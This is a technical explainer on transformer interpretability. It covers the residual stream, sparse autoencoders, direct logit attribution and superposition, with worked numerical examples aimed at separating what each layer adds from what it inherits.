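# Separating new from carried-forward information in the transformer residual stream

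## Transformers, features and sparse dictionaries

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Each layer in turn adds something to this vector, so the vector is a running total of everything the layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. They study it to learn how a model arrives at its output, because it holds the model's working information about the text. This is harder because new and old information are mixed together. The vector after layer 12, for example, contains both what layer 12 just added and what layers 1 to 11 had already added.

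### One token's path through the model

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) uses the example prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". We will follow its last token, "gave". A token's position is its place in the prompt. "John" occurs at two positions, and the model keeps a separate vector for each.

The model begins by looking up "gave" in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. In OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019), $d$ is 768. The row for "gave" is a vector that depends only on the word and, in some models, its place in the sentence, so at this stage it holds no information about John, Mary or the store.

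Then come the layers, each with an attention sub-layer followed by an MLP sub-layer. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what each head computes. The head multiplies the vector at "gave" by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every position up to and including "gave" by another to get keys. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the head's own dimension, is the score for that position. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head's output at position $i$ is then

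$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j ,$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and the learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies and where in the vector it lands. A head that gives most of its weight to "Mary" therefore carries something about Mary over to "gave". The sum stops at $j = i$ because the model is "decoder-only": a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

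The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix that expands it to a larger set of values, applies a nonlinear function to each value separately (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix that brings it back to $d$ numbers. The values just after the nonlinear function are the neurons. A common interpretation treats each neuron as a rule in which the first matrix holds a pattern to match, the second holds a vector, and the neuron's value sets how much of that vector the MLP adds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

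A residual connection adds each sub-layer's output to the vector the sub-layer started from, instead of replacing that vector. Modern models apply layer normalisation just before each sub-layer, recentring and rescaling the copy of the vector that the sub-layer receives. Some, such as Llama 2, only rescale it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "John gave", a good model should assign high logits to "Mary", "her" or "a", and a low one to "John".

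### Directions, features and a contested assumption

An activation vector is the list of $d$ numbers that part of the network produces at one token position, such as the residual stream after layer 6 or the output of one MLP. A direction is a vector of length one in the same $d$-dimensional space, and the dot product of an activation with a direction measures how far the activation extends along it.

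Researchers look for meaning in directions rather than single neurons because many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. There is even less reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean something, because no operation there treats individual coordinates as special, as Barez and colleagues explain.

What researchers want to find along these directions are features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural". The field has no agreed definition. Ferrando and colleagues describe a feature as typically a human-interpretable property of the input, whereas Barez and colleagues also require that the feature have a causal bearing on what the model does. Most attempts to take activations apart add an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: each feature corresponds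 to a direction, and an activation $h$ is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i ,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength on the input at hand. If this holds, a dot product suffices to read a feature and an addition suffices to insert one.

There is decent evidence that it holds for some features. Nanda and colleagues trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of a small GPT that had learned from records of Othello games. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99% in the fourth of seven layers. The model did represent the board linearly, but not in the terms the researchers tried first.

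Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, use this case and many others to argue that the hypothesis, as usually stated, is hard to test. The strong version, that all features are directions, has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several models place the numbers for two-digit addition on a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. The weak version, that some features are directions, survives any counterexample, because a feature that isn't a direction can always be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and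 one dataset. They also want researchers to separate two claims that are often conflated: that a linear readout can recover a feature, and that the model uses that linear representation to produce its output. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

The dispute has a practical edge for anyone who wants to split an activation into old and new parts. If features are directions, one can go through them and ask of each whether this layer added it. A feature arranged in a circle takes up a plane, and a layer could change "Monday" to "Tuesday" by moving the activation around the circle without bringing in any direction that was not already in use. On the other hand, Lee and colleagues note that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure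 in the middle layers, which is where most of the layer-by-layer work happens. (The theorems they review cover only the last layer, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.)

### Sparse autoencoders

Suppose the weighted-sum picture is roughly right. Someone still has to find the directions, and nobody has a list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a list from data: it takes an activation, describes it with a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, and rebuilds the activation from that description. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, popularised a version with an encoder and a decoder of one line each. For an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and a dictionary of $n$ directions,

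$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}} .$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and multiplies by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ to get $n$ scores, one per dictionary entry. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, sums the results and adds back the offset. Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to reduce the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the SAE in plain terms as picking $k$ vectors out of $n$ and rebuilding the input as their weighted sum.

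Each of the $n$ units is called a latent. Its activation is its entry in $z$ for a given input, and its direction is its decoder column. Latents are part of the dictionary, not the model, so evidence is needed to establish whether a given latent matches one of the model's features.

The dictionary normally has far more latents than the activation has dimensions. Lawson and colleagues mostly used 64 latents per dimension with $k = 32$. For Pythia-70m, a small open research model with $d = 512$, that gives 32,768 latents, about one in a thousand of which is active at a time. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. Dictionaries are this large because researchers suspect that models represent many more features than they have dimensions (superposition), in which case a dictionary of only $d$ entries would have to merge unrelated features. *How Many Features Can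 a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that, in theory, the number of features a layer can hold, with each one still readable by a linear probe, can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

A large dictionary needs sparsity because when $k$ is close to $d$, reconstructing the activation is trivial and the latents need not mean anything. But more sparsity is not always better. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having an entry for each, and would teach us nothing. Earlier SAEs encouraged sparsity by penalizing the total size of the latent activations, which also shrank activations that should have been large, whereas TopK needs no such penalty.

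Two known weaknesses of SAEs matter for comparing layers. The first is instability. Barez and colleagues report that when the same SAE is trained twice from different random starts, often fewer than half of the latents match, though common and clear-cut ones tend to recur. Dictionaries from neighbouring layers will therefore differ somewhat even if the layers do not. The second is absorption. A latent for "starts with S" may stay inactive on the word "short" because a more specific latent for "short" already includes part of its direction. Absorption is therefore one possible reason a latent seems to vanish from one layer to the next.

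### Comparing and replacing activations

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It compares their directions and ignores their lengths. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, and for (3, 4) and (−4, 3) it is 0. Lawson and colleagues compare the stream before and after a layer, and they interpret a value of 1 as "the layer left the information at this position unchanged". This interpretation is fair as long as length carries no information.

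Explained variance measures how well a reconstruction matches the original. It is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations, so a perfect copy scores 1 and a reconstruction that always equals the average activation scores 0. One dictionary that Lawson and colleagues trained on the model Pythia-1.4b leaves 0.106 of the variance unexplained, so its explained variance is about 0.89.

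Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts text. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39. To test a reconstruction, researchers substitute it for the real activation, run the remaining layers as usual, and record how much the loss rises. For the same Pythia-1.4b dictionary, it rises by 0.487, so the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to about 61% of its original value. The reconstruction therefore preserves the model's behaviour considerably less well than the 89% of variance explained would suggest.

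The two measures can rank dictionaries in opposite orders. Lawson and colleagues' dictionaries explained more of the variance in Gemma 2 2B (79%) than in Llama 3.2 3B (70%), but the loss also rose more in Gemma (1.483) than in Llama (0.347). The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it fits the general point that a small error along a direction the later layers depend on can raise the loss more than a large error elsewhere.

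Some papers, including *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026), also report "loss recovered", which usually compares the loss increase from using the reconstruction with the increase from replacing the activation with zeros. If zeros raise the loss by 10 and the reconstruction raises it by 0.5, the score is 95%. Gao and colleagues distrust this score because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well. The loss increase itself is safer to compare. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2%, but with its reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

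Ablation means removing or overwriting one part of the computation to see what depends on it, for example by setting one latent to zero at "gave" and checking whether the logit for "Mary" falls. The replacement can be zeros, the part's average value over many inputs, its value on a different input, or its value when noise corrupts the input. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise may push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Later components sometimes compensate for the missing part, and the ablation then understates how much that part contributed.

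### New and inherited parts

None of these tools tracks where information came from. Suppose an SAE trained on the stream after layer 12 has a latent that is active at "gave" and seems to mean "Mary is the one receiving something". Layer 12 may have computed this, or a head in layer 7 may have computed it and the stream carried it forward. The SAE's input is the sum of everything written to the stream so far, so the latent looks the same in both cases. *ReSAE* (2026) starts from this problem: dictionaries trained separately at each layer partly relearn what an earlier layer's activation already predicts.

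Subtracting the residual stream vector before layer 12 from the vector after it gives exactly what layer 12 added, but this is not enough to separate the information the layer contributed from the information it inherited. A layer can add more of a direction that was already present, or cancel one that an earlier layer wrote, and it is not obvious whether either should count as new information. Where feature directions overlap, a single addition also changes the readings of several features at once.

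## Why every layer writes to one shared vector

Subtraction recovers layer 12's update exactly because every sub-layer adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) works out the consequences of this design, and Ferrando and colleagues later based their description of transformers on it. The 2021 experiments cover only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but large models have the same additive structure.

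### Unrolling the sum

Take the vector at one position, such as "gave" in the example prompt. Call it $x^0$ before the first layer and $x^{\ell}$ after layer $\ell$. Write $o^{\ell,h}$ for the output of head $h$ in that layer and $m^{\ell}$ for the output of its MLP. The layer computes

$$x^{\ell,\mathrm{mid}} = x^{\ell-1} + \sum_{h} o^{\ell,h}, \qquad x^{\ell} = x^{\ell,\mathrm{mid}} + m^{\ell} .$$

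Substituting the first equation into the second gives $x^{\ell} = x^{\ell-1} + \Delta^{\ell}$, where the update $\Delta^{\ell}$ is the sum of the head outputs and the MLP output. The same equation holds one layer down, so $x^{\ell-1} = x^{\ell-2} + \Delta^{\ell-1}$. Repeating the substitution until only the embedding is left gives

$$x^{L} = x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{\ell} .$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Ignoring constant bias terms, its final vector at "gave" is the sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs.

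No matrix multiplication or nonlinear function changes the vector between one addition and the next, which is why Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. This is unusual, since even ResNets, image-recognition networks with a similar additive design, apply nonlinear functions on the stream or whenever a layer accesses it. In a network without the additions, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's, so something computed in layer 3 reaches layer 10 only if every layer in between copies it.

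In a transformer, by contrast, whatever layer 3 wrote appears in every later state with a coefficient of exactly one. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, both starting at 0, and layer 3 adds (2, 0). If layers 4 to 8 change only the second number, the first is still 2 when layer 9 receives it. A later layer would have to add (−2, 0) to remove it. Because of this persistence, Lawson and colleagues expected a latent, once active at a position, to stay active there at later layers.

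A layer's contribution remains a term in the sum, but whether a later layer can still read it depends on what other layers have written in the same direction. For example, if layer 5 adds (1, 0), the first number becomes 3, and nobody can tell from the 3 alone that it consists of a 2 from layer 3 and a 1 from layer 5.

### Virtual weights

Every head and MLP begins by multiplying the stream by one or more matrices and ends by multiplying its result by another. Elhage and colleagues call the first step reading and the last writing. Since the stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix multiplies each term separately, what a component reads splits into one part for each earlier component.

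A neuron in layer 3 has an output vector $w$, which the MLP multiplies by the neuron's value $n$ and adds to the stream. A neuron in layer 10 has an input vector $r$, and its value depends on the dot product of $r$ with the stream. Through the stream, the layer 3 neuron changes that dot product by $n\,(r \cdot w)$. If $r \cdot w$ is 0.2 and $n$ is 5, the change is 1. The number $r \cdot w$ is a virtual weight. It acts like a direct connection between the two neurons, though no matrix in the model contains it. For all pairs of neurons in these two layers, the virtual weights form the matrix product $W_{\mathrm{in}}^{(10)} W_{\mathrm{out}}^{(3)}$, which does not depend on the layers in between.

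Heads connect in the same way, except that the attention weight also scales the effect when information moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues used such products to explain how a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence, such as the name "Dursley" in the first Harry Potter book, which the model splits into several tokens. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. Heads in the second layer, called induction heads, use that information in their keys. When the first piece of "Dursley" appears again, an induction head can therefore find the position that followed it last time and copy the token from that position.

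The paper measured the connection between two heads by taking the size of the product of their matrices relative to the sizes of the factors, then subtracting the value expected for random matrices. The original figure showed strong links to only one first-layer head, but the code behind it had a bug. The corrected figure shows that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The main explanation still holds, but the heads interact more than the paper first reported.

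Virtual weights are rarely exactly zero, so a component can pick up small amounts of irrelevant information. This is one form of the interference that superposition produces.

### No privileged basis

Because every read and write is linear, the individual numbers in the stream have no special status. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, so that $Q^{\top} Q$ is the identity. Multiply the embedding and every write matrix by $Q$, and multiply every read matrix on its right by $Q^{\top}$. The first sub-layer now receives $Qx^0$ instead of $x^0$, but its read is

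$$\big(W_{\mathrm{in}} Q^{\top}\big)\big(Q x^0\big) = W_{\mathrm{in}}\, x^0 ,$$

as before. It therefore computes the same thing and writes the rotated version of its old output. The next sub-layer is in the same situation, and so on up to the unembedding, which undoes the rotation. Every number in the stream has changed and the predictions have not. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis.

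Normalisation complicates the argument a little. RMSNorm rescales a vector by dividing it by its length, which a rotation doesn't change. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, relies on this, but any learned scale for individual coordinates has to be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices first. Standard layer normalisation also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual remedy of folding the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices too.

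The choice of axes does matter for the neurons inside an MLP, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the argument on a trained model with 200 million parameters. Rotating all its matrices at random barely changed its loss of about 3.02, so its performance did not depend on the particular coordinates it used. Training had still made some coordinates stand out. In a typical layer of the unrotated model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, far out in the tails of the distribution.

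They ruled out layer normalisation as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding error, and tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. In its 12-million-parameter model, training with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam produced no privileged basis.

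By the rotation argument, lengths and angles are better than individual coordinates for comparing the stream before and after a layer, because no rotation changes them. But outlier coordinates can make even these measures misleading. Earlier work on large models had found coordinates up to 20 times larger than any other. A coordinate 20 times larger than the ordinary ones contributes at least 400 times as much to the squared length as any of them, so a few such outliers can keep the cosine similarity of two states close to 1 while most of the vector changes.

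### More writers than room

A single head can use only a small part of the stream. Its output passes through $W_O$, which in GPT-2 small maps 64 numbers to 768, so everything the head writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. Its queries, keys and values also have 64 dimensions each. A head has no direct effect on a later head that doesn't read from the subspace it writes to. Elhage and colleagues also found that in models with a large stream, the token embeddings and the unembedding mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves most of the space for the layers in between.

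The 12 heads of one GPT-2 small layer could together span all 768 dimensions of the residual stream, but their outputs tend to overlap. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used effective rank to measure how many dimensions the outputs use. Effective rank counts the directions along which a set of vectors varies, with weakly used directions counting for less. Across several model families, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

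In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping only the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output reversed 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing that output. MLP outputs needed 95% of their directions for the same recovery. So attention writes little to many of the stream's directions, while the MLP writes to almost all of them.

MLPs are also the main reason the residual stream is short of space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLPs have written to the stream, with a total of 100 neurons per dimension. About as many neurons in the second half have yet to read from it. This count probably overstates the demand for space, since many neurons are close to zero on any given token and some may write similar things, but the model can still hardly reserve a separate direction for each neuron.

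Components must therefore either use overlapping directions or clear a direction so that a later component can reuse it. The 2021 paper mentions both options without developing either. It says that the layers are "somehow communicating in superposition" but offers no theory of how that would work. In a comment added in February 2023, co-author Chris Olah recalled that he and his colleagues had suspected superposition was why they made so little progress on MLP neurons, and he pointed to later research that had taken the idea further.

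On clearing, or erasure, the paper is more specific. Consider a neuron whose input vector is $w$, of length one, and whose output vector is $-w$. With ReLU as the nonlinear function, it changes the stream from $x$ to

$$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x)\, w .$$

If the stream extends 3 units along $w$, the neuron subtracts all 3, but if the stream extends in the opposite direction, the neuron stays at zero and leaves the stream unchanged. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in strongly opposed directions, and attention heads that attend mainly to the current token and write back a negative version of some of what they read. They called these "hints" of memory management and noted that such components might delete information only under certain conditions.

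The caution is justified, because weights show only what a component could cancel. It takes experiments that intervene on the stream to establish whether an earlier layer wrote anything for the component to cancel, and whether removing it matters to the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues expected a vector this crowded to be unusually hard to interpret. They gave this as a major reason for not analysing it directly, and instead followed the paths between individual components. Their equation makes it possible to divide the activation after a layer into a new component and a carried-forward component, but only later authors explicitly proposed doing so. *ReSAE*, for example, uses a linear map plus a constant to predict as much of the activation as it can from an earlier layer, then trains dictionaries on the remainder.

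### Direct logit attribution

The simplest use of the exact sum is to find out which components pushed the model towards a given token. Ignoring the final normalisation for now, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ acts on each term of the last state separately, so the logits are a sum too:

$$W_U\, x^{L} = W_U\, x^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Big( \sum_{h} W_U\, o^{\ell,h} + W_U\, m^{\ell} \Big) .$$

A component's direct logit attribution is its term in this sum. For the token "Mary", it is the dot product of the component's output with the vector for "Mary" in the unembedding matrix. Suppose this is 3 for a certain head at "gave", and 1 for the token "John". The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so the relevant figure is the difference of 2 in favour of "Mary".

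One can further split an MLP's term into its neurons, or a head's term into the positions it attended to. The term $W_U x^0$ does not depend on any layer, so it can capture only which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

A related method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the whole stream partway through the model. Because the stream is a sum, the result after layer 6 is the embedding's term plus the direct attributions of everything in layers 1 to 6. Direct logit attribution gives these terms separately.

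Direct logit attribution measures only a layer's direct effect on the logits, so a layer's update can score close to zero and still matter a great deal to the final answer if it mainly affects what later layers do. For example, the first-layer head that helps an induction head find its target may do little to the logits itself. The induction head would attend to the wrong place without it, but direct logit attribution attributes the effect to the induction head.

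### Where additivity ends

The contributions add up exactly in the stream, but later layers receive a normalised copy. Suppose the stream is the sum of an old contribution (3, 0) and a new one (0, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If the new contribution were (0, 8), the length would be about 8.5 and the first coordinate would fall to 0.35 after normalisation. The next component would then receive little more than half as much of the old contribution, even though that contribution hasn't changed. A layer can weaken everything written before it, without cancelling any of it, by adding a long vector in some other direction.

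Elhage and colleagues treat the normalisation's scale as a factor that varies from input to input, and fold the rest of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights. This keeps the equations linear for any one input, but they acknowledge that it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

Most researchers do something similar with direct logit attribution, recording the scale on a normal run and holding it fixed. The attributions still add up to that run's logits, apart from a constant. They do not show what the logits would be if one component were missing, because removing it would also change the scale.

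In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the usual attribution for each attention head in GPT-2 small with the head's true effect. They measured the true effect as the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state and normalised again. Although the usual attribution starts from an exact equation, its error was large. On 1,000 passages, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30 to 66%).

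They then briefly retrained the model to work with a constant in place of the varying scale, and the gap fell to zero. The same retraining worked on all four sizes of GPT-2 and raised the loss by less than 0.1 on their filtered test set, but the resulting models were overconfident.

Removing the normalisation does not make the rest of the model linear. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, and found it no more accurate in the retrained GPT-2 small. They concluded that other nonlinear parts of the model probably caused its errors.

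An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum over everything written at its position. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, each sum has 144 terms, so a single score is the sum of 20,736 pairwise products. The softmax then makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of the other positions. Both steps are nonlinear, so Elhage and colleagues record the attention weights and hold them fixed, which makes the output of an attention-only model a linear function of its input tokens.

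They have no such remedy for MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 activates only when its input exceeds 1, and layers 2 and 9 contribute 0.7 and 0.6. The neuron activates, but neither contribution would have been enough alone. Its output is unambiguously part of layer 10's update, but there is no unique way to divide the credit for it between layers 2 and 9.

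*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated note, argues that the additive structure is of little use to researchers. If someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 6, the updates from layers 7 to 12 all change in response, so the state at layer 12 is not the old state plus $v$. The note adds that any network's latest state is trivially a weighted sum of its layer outputs, if the earlier outputs can have a weight of zero.

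The first objection is correct, and it applies to any method that edits the stream and assumes the architecture guarantees that the edit will carry through unchanged. The second overlooks the weight of one on earlier outputs, which sets transformers apart and lets layer 10 read what layer 3 wrote without relying on the layers between them. However, the sum describes only the run that produced it, so a researcher has to run the later layers again to see the effect of changing one term.

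## Superposition in theory, toy models and a small transformer

The 2021 framework did not explain how layers could share directions and still keep features distinguishable. The usual explanation is that features lie along nearly perpendicular directions, since a $d$-dimensional space can hold far more of these than the $d$ directions that can be exactly perpendicular. It also assumes that most features are inactive on any given token, so the small overlaps between their directions seldom add up to much.

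### The noise in a single reading

Suppose every feature has a random direction $\phi_i$ of length one, and that $k$ features, the set $S$, are active with strength 1. The activation is the sum of their directions. Taking its dot product with $\phi_j$ to read feature $j$ gives

$$\phi_j \cdot h = \mathbf{1}[j \in S] + \sum_{i \in S,\, i \neq j} \phi_j \cdot \phi_i .$$

The first term is the correct answer, 1 if feature $j$ is active and 0 if not. The second is interference. We can estimate its size by rotating the axes so that $\phi_j$ lies along the first one. Each $\phi_j \cdot \phi_i$ is then the first coordinate of a random unit vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each has an average square of $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so each term has mean 0 and variance $1/d$. The terms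 are independent, so their variances add up to about $k/d$, and the typical interference is $\sqrt{k/d}$.

With $d = 4{,}096$ and $k = 100$ this is 0.156, against a true signal of 1. If we call a feature active whenever its reading exceeds 0.5, we wrongly call an inactive feature active only when its reading is more than 3.2 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 0.07% of the time. But with a million features, about 690 inactive ones would pass the threshold alongside the 100 that are active.

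The total number of features $n$ therefore matters, but only weakly. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derive the exact distribution of these readings for random Gaussian directions. They show that with the best threshold, reading every feature correctly takes about

$$d \approx k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln (n-k)}\right)^2$$

dimensions when $k$ and $n/k$ are large. For 100 active features out of a million, the formula gives roughly 6,900 dimensions, and for ten million only about 7,600.

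These figures assume that the active features are a random selection. Li and colleagues also consider an adversary who picks active features whose directions overlap positively with the one being read. Interference then grows in proportion to $k$ instead of $\sqrt{k}$. In 4,096 dimensions a typical overlap is 1/64. If 100 active features all overlapped with $\phi_j$ by that amount and with the same sign, they would add 1.56 to the reading, more than the feature itself adds. In a real model, neither the active features nor their directions are chosen at random, so the noise could be higher or lower than $\sqrt{k/d}$.

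### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training produces such arrangements without anyone building them in. They used synthetic data so that they would know the true features. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. A value is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into $d$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

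$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} h + b) .$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. A control model leaves out the ReLU, which makes it linear. Both models minimise a weighted squared error,

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2 ,$$

where the importance $I_i$ sets how much a mistake on feature $i$ costs.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model represents depends on their sparsity. When the features are always active, the model gives perpendicular directions to the two most important and ignores the other three. When they are rarely active, it represents more than two. If all five are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, their directions form a regular pentagon.

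In the pentagon, the ReLU and a negative bias can remove interference when only one feature is active. If feature 1 has value 1 and the others are zero, the five readings going round the pentagon are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zeros, and a bias of −0.31 would remove the two small positive ones. That bias would also lower the reading for feature 1 to 0.69, but longer feature vectors can compensate. The trained models do combine a slight negative bias with longer vectors.

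The scheme fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, the model computes only 0.19 for each before adding the bias, but 0.62 for feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive. When each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more of the five are active together on only about 2% of inputs, so the model can tolerate these errors.

The larger runs followed the same pattern. With 20 features in five dimensions, each 0.7 times as important as the one before, the linear model always kept the five most important. The ReLU model did the same on dense data. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, first by overlapping the less important features and eventually by overlapping the most important ones too. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions looked similar.

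### Sudden changes and regular shapes

A feature can have its own dimension, share one, or not be represented at all. To see how a model switches between these outcomes, Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and a single dimension. They varied how often the features were active and how important the second feature was, from 0.1 to 10 times the importance of the first. The outcome changed abruptly at certain combinations of frequency and importance, both in the trained models and in a calculation of which arrangement has the lowest loss.

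A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose two equally important features are each active with probability $p$, and the model has no bias. Ignoring one feature gives an average loss of $p/3$, since the mean square of an active value is 1/3. Giving the features opposite directions causes loss only when both are active. The average loss in that case is 1/3, so the overall average is $p^2/3$. At $p = 0.1$, this is one tenth of the loss from ignoring a feature. At $p = 1$, the two losses are equal, but adding a bias lets the model output the ignored feature's average value, which reduces the loss from ignoring it to 1/12. The best arrangement changes where the two losses cross.

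To study the shapes, the researchers gave 400 equally important features only 30 dimensions and measured how much of a dimension each feature had:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2} ,$$

where $W_i$ is column $i$ of $W$ and $\hat{W}_i$ is the same vector scaled to length one. A feature that overlaps with no other scores 1, and two features in opposite directions score 1/2 each. Instead of spreading out evenly, the scores clustered at particular fractions: 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Separate shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only within their own shape.

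The model gave features that tend to occur together nearly perpendicular directions when it had room. With less room it placed them close together, and with less still it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together shared space more freely. If large models do the same, the features active on one token may overlap less than random directions would, which makes it easier to separate what a layer added from what was already there. But when several layers write features about the same topic, those features could also end up close together or merged.

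In another experiment, the model had to compute the absolute value of each of 100 input features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so it handles only 20. When the inputs were sparse, the trained model handled more features than it had neurons. In one recurring pattern, a neuron stored two features with very unequal weights, so that only one interfered with the other, and a second neuron suppressed the worst of the interference. Superposition can therefore support some computation as well as storage.

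Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They expect superposition to carry over, along with the mix of neurons that respond to one feature and neurons that respond to several. They are much less sure about the geometry, which they describe as almost "too elegant to be true" and probably in part a quirk of the toy model. The toy model also has only one bottleneck, so it can't show what happens when successive layers write to the same vector.

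### How errors grow with depth

In the residual stream, the $k$ in $\sqrt{k/d}$ counts every active feature in the vector, whichever layer wrote it. A new feature's direction typically overlaps with each inherited one by about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, so the new and inherited features slightly shift each other's readings. Suppose each of 32 layers writes 50 new features at a position and nothing removes the old ones. The final vector then holds 1,600 features, and in 4,096 dimensions the noise is $\sqrt{1600/4096}$, or 0.625, which is large compared with a signal of 1.

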